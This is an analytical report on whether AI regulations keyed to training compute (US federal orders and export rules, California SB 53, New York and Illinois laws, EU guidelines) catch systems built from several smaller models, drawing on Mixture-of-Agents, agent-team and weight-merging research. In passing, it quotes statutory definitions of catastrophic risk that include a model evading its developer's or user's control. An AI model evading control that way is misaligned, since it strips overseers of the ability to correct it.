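President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule as of November 2024, the date of the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. The revocation removed the instruction that BIS was trying to carry out, but left in place the Defense Production Act of 1950, the statute BIS relied on for its power to demand the information.

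A week before leaving office, the Biden administration had introduced another 10^26 threshold, this time in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models to any other country. The rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were closed-weight, meaning the developer had not published the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

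For export control purposes, a company that sent A, B and C abroad, together with the program connecting them, would have exported three sets of weights, each below the threshold. The 10^26 test did not depend on how the recipient would use them together.

According to the National Law Review, the framework exempted models derived from open models, whose weights anyone can download, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25.

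Counting only the extra training makes sense for export control, since a foreign buyer can already download the open model. But running several open models side by side involves no extra training, so it could never have reached the limit, however capable the combined system was.

The control on closed models also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have become exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to classify the model.

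Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework. BIS announced the framework's withdrawal that month and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, promised to replace it.

### Federal rules in late 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is the closest successor to Biden's reporting duty, but it selects models by capability instead of compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a classified benchmarking process for deciding whether an AI system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", with a definition due by 1 August. The order's text in the Federal Register provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted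 partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

In principle, a capability test is better suited to composite systems. Evaluators could give the same hacking tasks to one large model and to a program that calls A, B and C, and compare the results without knowing how much compute went into either. But the category is still a type of model, and the government would see the combination before release only if a developer chose to submit it.

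Training compute probably remains a criterion in one federal measure, the Treasury Department's rule on outbound investment. Since 2 January 2025, the rule has banned some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI businesses and required notice of others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) confirms that the rule stays in force until Treasury issues new regulations. Treasury has until March 2027 to do so, 450 days from 18 December 2025, when Trump signed the act described in JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. Any compute test in the rule would determine what American investors must report or avoid, but would not require the developers of A, B and C to report their models or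 test the combination.

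## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, came first, and the other two states copied most of its definitions. Under all three laws, a company has duties only if it trained such a model, and the heavier duties apply only if it also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A system built entirely from models below 10^26 creates no duties, however large the company behind it. If one of the models is above 10^26, the company that trained it has the duties, even if another company built the system.

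### One test for the model, another for the company

The official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four terms, each of which relies on the one before:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
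- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that it plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. A company that plans three models of 6 × 10^25 operations each does not qualify, even if it budgets for all three together.

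Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

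| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, as are false statements about its own framework |
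| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Not required | Required, and the developer must follow it |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | Not required | Normally every three months |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows why the lighter set of duties is rather weak. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the whole act, includes a penalty clause that applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published a transparency report would break the law, but the state's Attorney General could not seek a penalty under that clause. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis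 for legislators.

A company can't avoid the revenue test by moving its business into subsidiaries, because the test includes affiliates' revenue. SB 53 has no similar rule for compute. If a corporate group trained A, B and C in three separate subsidiaries with $200 million in revenue each, the group's revenue would total $600 million, but each model's 6 × 10^25 operations would be counted separately. None of the subsidiaries would be a frontier developer, so the revenue test would never apply.

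### Could the whole system be a "model"?

A, B and C are easier to treat as one model under SB 53 than under the EU's AI Act or Biden's executive order. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a program that calls three models fits that description. SB 53 has no separate definition of an AI system that this broad reading would make redundant. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A lawyer could therefore argue that A, B and C, sold as one product, are a single foundation model that took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train.

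The rest of the act makes this argument hard to sustain. The act counts compute from "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material modification of the model, but A, B and C each had a separate original run. Calling B a modification of A doesn't help, because B's developer did not use 6 × 10^25 operations to modify A. Under the act, deploying a frontier model also includes making it available for "combination with other software", which suggests that the model is one part of the combination.

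SB 53 probably uses the word "system" because it applies an existing definition to a new term, and not to widen the idea of a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, used the same words to define "artificial intelligence" in general.

Even if a court accepted the argument and treated the system as a frontier model, usually no company would have duties under SB 53. The law places duties only on developers, and a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. If three companies trained A, B and C, none of them has used that much, and the company that connected the models has used almost nothing. The argument could matter if one company trained all three models and sold them as a single product. That company would probably still win, but the law's wording leaves the most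 doubt in its case.

### Three versions of a composite system

Take again the system in which A plans a job, B writes the code and C checks it.

**If all three models are below 10^26 training operations,** SB 53 imposes no duties on anyone, even if one company with $50 billion in revenue trained all three and built the system. The state might not hear of an accident either. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it defines these as incidents involving a frontier model. The act encourages voluntary reports about smaller foundation models, but only from companies that are already frontier developers.

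**One model is above 10^26, and the same company built the system.** In this case, A is replaced by D, a planning model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company that trained B, C and D is a frontier developer because of D. It must publish a transparency report on D when it releases the system, because customers who use the system are using D. It does not have to publish one on B or C.

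If the company's revenue is above $500 million, it also needs a framework for managing catastrophic risks from D. That framework should cover what D can do with B and C, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from the developer's own "use" of a frontier model. If D could plan a cyberattack and have B write the code for each step, the company would have to consider that risk. It would not have to consider what B and C could do without D.

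The law is less clear if the company releases D alone and connects it to B and C six months later. The company would need a new transparency report only if the result was a "substantially modified version" of D. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but it requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could reasonably treat D as unmodified because its weights are the same, while another could count any change that gives D major new abilities as a substantial modification. So whether the public learns about the combination may depend on the company's own policy.

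SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader than its other rules. They protect a frontier developer's employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and for these rules the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. Such an employee at D's developer could therefore warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from B and C alone and be protected from retaliation. The rules would not apply to an employee of a company that had trained only A, B and C.

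**One model is above 10^26, and another company supplied it.** A supplier trained D, the model above 10^26, and a separate company, the integrator, trained B and C and built the system. The supplier is a frontier developer and must publish its transparency report by the time it makes D available to the integrator, because providing a model for combination with other software counts as deployment.

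The integrator has no obligations under SB 53, even with $50 billion in revenue, because it has not trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the matching definition in New York's law the same way, concluding that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

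The integrator's revenue counts toward the supplier's only if the two are affiliates. If the supplier had $300 million in revenue, it would owe only the lighter duties, so nobody would have to publish a risk framework for D or send the state any risk assessments, even though a very large company was selling the system.

Incident reporting also works less well when two companies are involved. The supplier must report an incident involving D within 15 days of discovering it, but the integrator is likely to discover it first. SB 53 does not require the integrator to tell the supplier or the state, though the integrator could file a report as a member of the public. A sensible supplier would require the integrator, by contract, to notify it of incidents.

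Systems that include a frontier model should become more common. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Any of these could serve as the planner in someone else's product, so the division of duties between supplier and integrator is likely to matter more in practice.

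### Harm "in combination with other software"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion is the closest the law comes to addressing composite systems.

Suppose a criminal uses the system containing D, B and C to attack a power company. D might only translate the criminal's request into English, while B finds the weakness in the company's network and writes the code to exploit it. Any translation program could have done D's part, so D's developer would have a good argument that D did not materially contribute. But if D selects the power company as a target, breaks the attack into steps and sends B instructions for the code, D's contribution is plainly material and the exclusion does not apply.

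A case would be much harder to judge if D did something necessary but ordinary, such as keeping a list of the tasks B had finished. SB 53 does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material.

The exclusion narrows the definition of catastrophic risk and is relevant only if the system already contains a frontier model, so it doesn't bring A, B and C within the law. It narrows the definition only slightly, because the main part already requires the developer's activities with the frontier model to contribute materially to the harm. The exclusion matters for composite systems because, if the law excludes combined harm where the frontier model's part was immaterial, a developer should assume that combined harm counts where the model's part was material.

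The vetoed SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it referred to other software "including other models", words that SB 53 leaves out. The omission probably makes little difference, since an AI model is software in the ordinary sense. More importantly, SB 1047's exclusion depended on whether the large model had materially contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm. Suppose D spends a month improving B's hacking tools, and B later uses them in an attack in which D plays no part. D clearly contributed to B's ability to cause harm, but under SB 53, D's developer could argue that D contributed to the tools and not to the harm.

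### SB 1047's derivatives

SB 1047 went further than SB 53 in making developers responsible for what others might build with their models. Apart from a separate rule for fine-tuned models, its duties applied to "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The cost condition would have excluded some models just above the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, D would have cost $84 million, so the bill would not have covered it. This comparison therefore assumes that D took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $105 million.

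The bill also created the category of "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with certain later changes, and copies combined with other software. A system in which D directed B and C would have been a derivative of D.

The last item, copies combined with other software, was added to the list during the bill's passage. A June draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) did not list these copies separately. But that draft already counted combining a model with other software as a "post-training modification", and a copy with such a modification as a derivative, so the final text made their inclusion explicit.

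Before training D, its developer would have had to write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether D or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack. It could not have released D for public use if there was an unreasonable risk that D or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish their approach and follow it, but it doesn't forbid them to release a model if the risk is too high.

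A company that both trained D and built the system would have had to account for the combination in its tests. If an integrator built the system, these duties would still have belonged to D's developer, and connecting D to other models would not by itself have made the integrator a "developer" under SB 1047. D's developer would have had to consider in advance what kinds of systems customers might build, although its duty to be able to shut down derivatives covered only those under its control.

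None of this would have applied to A, B and C. A derivative had to contain or come from a copy of a covered model, and the three models, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each, were not covered. The bill would have extended the duties for a large model to the software around it, but it had no rule for adding together the training compute of smaller models, so combining the three would not have made them covered.

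### Models behind the frontier

California's legislators knew that SB 53 left out smaller models. The act's findings describe a need to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists dropping them among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

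These findings explain why A, B and C have no duties if three small companies trained them. They explain this much less well if one very large company trained all three, because the exemption then protects a company that could easily afford to comply. The finding about future risks also covers models individually and does not mention the possibility that several of them could become dangerous in combination.

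SB 53 requires a yearly review that could cover the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It reports to the Legislature and can't change the definitions itself. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but the late amendments removed that power.

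The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of companies, academics and open-source developers. It must also consider:

- whether a company can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the definition will apply to it;
- how complicated it is to work out whether the definition applies;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

A rule that added up the compute of all the models in a system would do badly on all three. As with the EU's notification duty, nobody would know the sum until an integrator chose the models, and perhaps not even then. An outsider might not know which models the system used. The department might find it easier to recommend a rule for cases where a single company trains several models for one product, because that company would have its plans and compute figures from the start.

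### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally had a different trigger. Its definition of a frontier model required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, with a lower cost threshold for some distilled models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute in aggregate. This is the closest any of the three states came to aggregation, but it added up dollars instead of operations. A company that had trained only A, B and C would still have been outside the law because none of them was a frontier model.

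Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the cost tests with California's tests for compute and revenue. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging from the three laws.

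| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test for the model | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the company, with affiliates | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Person" includes a group acting in concert | No such definition in SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
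| Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law has a rule for AI systems built from several models. Both use the word "combination" only where California does, in the definition of "deploy" and in the exclusion for harm to which the frontier model did not materially contribute. Both require developers to report incidents involving "one or more of its frontier models", but each of those models must pass the 10^26 threshold by itself. New York's law refers to systems in its findings and in its definition of an AI model. Illinois does not define "artificial intelligence model", so the argument that a bundle of models is a "machine-based system" has less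 support there.

The definition of "person" could matter when companies work together. Suppose three companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to training a single model, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26. No company has used enough compute alone, but in New York and Illinois the three could count as one person acting in concert, and that person would be a frontier developer. If the companies instead work together to train A, B and C as three separate models, the definition has little effect, because the group still hasn't trained a frontier model despite using the same total compute.

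Both states also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts. The clause that sets the fines for not filing applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. An integrator that has trained only B and C and runs D inside its own product should not have to file, though the clause, read alone, might seem to cover it. The fines are for operating without a disclosure that the law requires, and both laws require one only from large frontier developers, which this integrator is not.

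An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will run the RAISE Act. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, which might include asking frontier developers which other models they connect to their own. It probably could not use its power to implement the act to extend the duties to companies that have never trained a frontier model. It would have to ask the legislature to do that. From 2028, the office's yearly report must include any changes to the law it recommends, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029.

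## Separately trained models run together or merged into one

When a program only calls several models, the laws described so far compare each model with the threshold separately, so A, B and C stay below it however well they work together. This would be a serious gap if three models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP could together do what one model of 1.8 × 10^25 can. In experiments so far, some groups of models have done much better than a single model and others much worse, and the group's total training compute seems to have little to do with the difference. The EU does add compute together when a developer merges the weights of several models into one, so the same two models can be above or below the threshold depending on whether they are merged or only called by a program.

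### Mixture-of-Agents

One well-known way to run finished models together is called Mixture-of-Agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, found that a language model tends to answer better if it first sees other models' answers to the same question, even when those answers are worse than its own. They built a system around this finding, using six open models and three layers:

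1. Each of the six models answers the user's question separately. In this role the models are "proposers".
2. Each model then receives the question again along with all six answers, and writes an improved answer.
3. One model, the "aggregator", receives the six improved answers and writes the final one.

This takes 13 model calls for one answer, all of them inference.

In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". WizardLM, one of the six models, mentioned that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, and Llama 3 explained that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and the guitarist Santana. The aggregator, Qwen1.5 110B, combined these details into one answer. An automatic grader gave that answer 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the answer Qwen wrote alone. WizardLM's answer also scored 0.99, so in this case the system only matched its best member.

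The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for the length of the answers. In June 2024 the six-model system scored 65.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the leading model on the test, scored 57.5%, and WizardLM, the best of the six models on its own, scored 51.3%. On a second test, MT-Bench, the system narrowly beat GPT-4o, scoring 9.25 out of 10 to GPT-4o's 9.19.

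Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The result still matters here because six models, each probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, together beat a model probably trained with more.

### Adding up the six models

The formula 6 × P × D gives a rough estimate of each model's training compute. For the three mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral, WizardLM and DBRX, P is the number of active parameters.

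| Model | P | D | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| DBRX (Databricks) | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen1.5 110B (Alibaba) | 110 billion | 3 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 39 billion | 3 trillion (assumed) | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B (Microsoft) | 39 billion | Fine-tuned from Mixtral | Little beyond Mixtral's |
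| **Sum** | | | **1.3 × 10^25** |

Meta and Databricks announced their models' training token counts. The count for the Qwen models is less certain, and Mistral has not disclosed one for Mixtral. But Llama 3 and DBRX together account for 8.9 × 10^24, so the total passes 10^25 even if the other three models were each trained on only a trillion tokens.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. Outside estimates of a few times 10^25 FLOP are little better than educated guesses. Wang and colleagues had to use a rumoured size for GPT-4 to plot the compute needed to run it.

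The sum is above the EU threshold, and the system performed like a model above it. Later work suggests that this match is a coincidence, so it may not support aggregation.

### Six answers from one model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the improvement came from mixing different models or from having several answers to work with. They took six answers from WizardLM alone and had Qwen1.5 110B combine them. This scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, while a two-layer system with all six models as proposers scored 59.1%. The WizardLM-only system also did about as well as the three-layer system.

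The WizardLM version contains only two different models. By the figures above, their training compute adds up to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the total for all six models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for summed compute would have covered the six-model system but exempted the WizardLM version, which is stronger.

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite result, with 61.3% for six different proposers and 56.7% for six answers from one model. But that one model was apparently Qwen1.5 110B, since another of their tables lists the same 56.7% for it. That table also gives 63.8% for WizardLM as the only proposer, which is higher than the score for all six, so the two papers' data agree much more than their conclusions do.

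AlpacaEval is a poor test of the abilities that worry legislators. Two fine-tuned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 72.4% and 76.7% by themselves, above every mixture described so far. Training a model of that size, even on 10 trillion tokens, would take only 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers had tuned both models on judgements about which answers are better, which is close to what AlpacaEval measures, so their scores don't show that they were more capable than GPT-4o in general.

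Li and colleagues therefore also used tests with right and wrong answers: MMLU for general knowledge, CRUX for understanding code and MATH for competition mathematics. They took three small models, each the best of the three at one of these subjects, and tried 13 mixtures of them. In every mixture, the proposers gave six answers in total, and the model best at general knowledge combined them.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
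|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model, combined by the general-knowledge model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Every mixture did worse on code and mathematics than asking the best model once, even though adding the other two models increased the system's summed training compute.

Mixtures compare better when the questions come from all three subjects and the system doesn't know which subject each one belongs to, which is closer to how people use a general assistant. The best mixture then averaged 60.0%, against 59.7% for six answers from the best all-round model. Choosing the right specialist for each subject would have raised the average to 62.7%. A program that sends each question to A, B or C could therefore do better than any of them alone if the three have different strengths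 and the program chooses well.

To find out what makes a mixture work, Li and colleagues fitted a simple equation to about 70 mixtures on each test:

t = αq + βd + γ

Here t is the mixture's score, q the average accuracy of the proposers, and d the diversity of their answers. The equation explained roughly 70% of the variation in scores. Quality and diversity both raised the score, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests. On CRUX, a typical difference in quality corresponded to about 4.5 points, and a typical difference in diversity to about 1.4.

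The equation shows why summed compute is a misleading guide to performance. Every added model raises the sum, but a weak one lowers q, and performance falls if the extra diversity doesn't make up for that.

### When a team of agents helps

Mixture-of-Agents answers a question in one go, but many newer systems consist of agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

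The study compared four ways of organising a team of agents. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them. Under central coordination, one agent divides the work among the others and reviews what they produce. Decentralised agents debate until they agree. Hybrid teams have a coordinator, but their members can also talk to each other. Each team had the same tools and roughly the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so it could not outperform the single agent just by doing more work.

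| Task | Best team compared with a single agent | Worst team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes in average scores. In financial analysis, central coordination raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631. In Minecraft, where the agent has to craft objects from a limited stock of materials, using independent agents lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.170.

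The records of the agents' work explain much of the contrast. A single agent made a stone wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used up its budget on messages. In financial analysis, however, several agents could investigate different sources at the same time, while a single agent had to go through them one by one and ran out of steps.

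Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, adding agents should become less useful on any given task as the models improve, although people will also give them harder tasks. Some of the evidence is thin, because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination. The study also limited each team to a single agent's budget, which a company that cared about results more than cost would not do.

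Each combination paired one model with one structure, so a team was in effect several copies of the same model. The developers did no extra training for either the teams that gained 81% or those that lost 70%. The difference came from the task and how the agents divided it.

### Ten copies of one model

Ten copies of A have a summed training compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold, but A was trained only once, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law added up training compute for every copy, almost any popular model would exceed the threshold, because companies run many copies at once to serve customers.

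The obvious fix is to count each training run once. Ten copies of A would then count as 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as one copy. If the tenth copy were fine-tuned with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the total would be 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP, because the ten models share all their other training.

Counting a model's training compute once, however many copies run, is a sensible way to measure training, but it doesn't predict performance. A team of copies would have the same total as a single agent, even where the team scores 81% higher. Counting every copy wouldn't predict performance either, because the team would also have a higher total in Minecraft planning, where teams did far worse.

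The evidence supports judging a system by its best model more than by the models' total training compute. On MMLU, Li and colleagues explained 90% of the variation in scores, up from 77%, when they gave the stronger proposers more weight in q. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every team structure. The EU compares each model with the threshold separately, which is roughly equivalent to looking at the largest one. This practice is therefore less arbitrary than it may seem, but it misses the gains from combining models well.

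### General ability from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of it. Companies have a reason to build many specialised agents because these are often cheaper than one very capable model, and common communication standards let agents find and delegate tasks to one another. The network's abilities could grow slowly, or they could jump when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work.

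In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent manages a financial report while others search for company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. The example doesn't show much, since a single agent with the same tools could attempt the whole report. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence that teams can have an advantage at this kind of work, though the results concern one narrow field and not general ability. Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis about future networks, and no experiment has tested it on that scale.

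If they are right, a training threshold would be unlikely to give any warning, because no developer would plan the network as a training run, and a better program for dividing up work might need no training at all. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. This would require measuring what the network does, but not knowing its members' training compute.

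### Merging weights

A developer can also merge the models' weights. Plain averaging works mainly for models that started as copies of one original, because their parameters still have corresponding roles. Two models trained from scratch usually organise what they have learned differently, so a parameter in one has no particular connection with the parameter in the same position in the other. Averaging them would probably produce a useless model.

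In 2024, researchers at Meta published a more elaborate way to combine models, called Branch-Train-MiX. The developer starts with several copies of one seed model, which was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in the researchers' experiments, and trains each copy separately on a different subject, such as mathematics or computer code. Each copy contains blocks of parameters called feed-forward layers. The developer places these side by side in a single network, where they become its "experts", and averages most of the remaining parameters. A final round of training trains the network to choose which experts to use for each token.

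The result is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Its developer can release it as a single set of weights, and users need not know that its parts were once separate models. One advantage of the method is that the copies can train on different machines without constantly exchanging data.

A developer could try something similar with A and B if their architectures were close enough. Since the two have no common ancestor, their parts would probably need much more training together before they worked as one network. The rest of this section assumes that the developer has succeeded, and ignores the extra training to keep the numbers simple.

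### The EU rule on combined weights

Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when weights are combined into a new model, the compute used to produce them counts toward that model's cumulative total. The rule covers merging and averaging weights, as well as building existing weights into a new model, for instance by using them as the starting point for training.

A model merged from A and B therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If a program calls A and B instead, the presumption depends on each model's own training compute, and both models are below the threshold.

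| | A program calls both A and B | A developer merges A and B |
|---|---|---|
| New model | No | Yes |
| Compute to compare with 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 for A and 6 × 10^24 for B | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | No | Yes |
| Inference compute for each token, if both models process it | About 4 × 10^11 | About 2 × 10^11 if the merged model uses 100 billion parameters per token |

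Merging takes very little computation, so if only the merge counted, a developer could train a model in pieces, join them and report almost no compute. Counting both earlier training runs also fits the Commission's general principle that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, since the merged model's abilities come from both runs.

The rule applies whether or not the merge succeeds. A bad merge of A and B could be less capable than A and still have twice A's counted compute. Its provider could contest the classification with test results, but would have to notify the Commission and carry the burden of proof. A program that calls A and B may be more capable than the merged model, but its builder would not face this classification.

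This gives a company close to the threshold some reason to run its models together instead of merging them. The incentive is probably modest for a product with many users, because running both models on every question costs about twice as much as running one merged model the size of A. It could matter more for a small number of valuable tasks, where the company would be willing to pay for the extra inference.

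### What the rule leaves open

The most important question is how to count the compute used to train a base model that several models share. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each on a different subject with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and then merges the two.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor counted once | 4 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
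| Ancestor counted with each copy | 6 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Whether the merged model is above or below the threshold depends on the answer, which the annex to the guidelines doesn't give. The Commission asks for the compute "used to train the combined model weights". Someone could read this as an instruction to add together the training compute of each copy, which gives the second total.

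The first total is much easier to defend. The company performed 8 × 10^24 operations, and its chip records would give the same figure under the hardware method of estimation, which the Commission also accepts. Counting the ancestor with each copy would also produce absurd totals. A developer who averaged ten lightly fine-tuned versions of A would have to report more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that might barely differ from A. Whether to count the ancestor once or with each copy will matter in most real cases, because merging works best with models that share an ancestor. The Commission could settle this with one sentence in its next revision.

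It is also unclear how much compute to count when a developer uses only part of a model. In Branch-Train-MiX, the developer keeps each copy's feed-forward layers and averages most of the rest. A developer could use even less of a model, for example by putting a tenth of B's layers into A. It is unclear whether the developer should then add all 6 × 10^24 FLOP of B's training or only a tenth of it. B's layers were trained together, so none of them would be the same without the full run. That is a reason to count all of it, as is the general principle of counting compute that contributed to capabilities. But A would then pass the threshold even if B's layers had made almost no difference.

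Weighted averages raise the same problem. A developer who takes 99% of each parameter's value from A and 1% from B has still combined two sets of weights, and paragraph 121 does not reduce B's share of the compute in proportion. A minimum level of influence would be sensible, though developers would find influence hard to measure.

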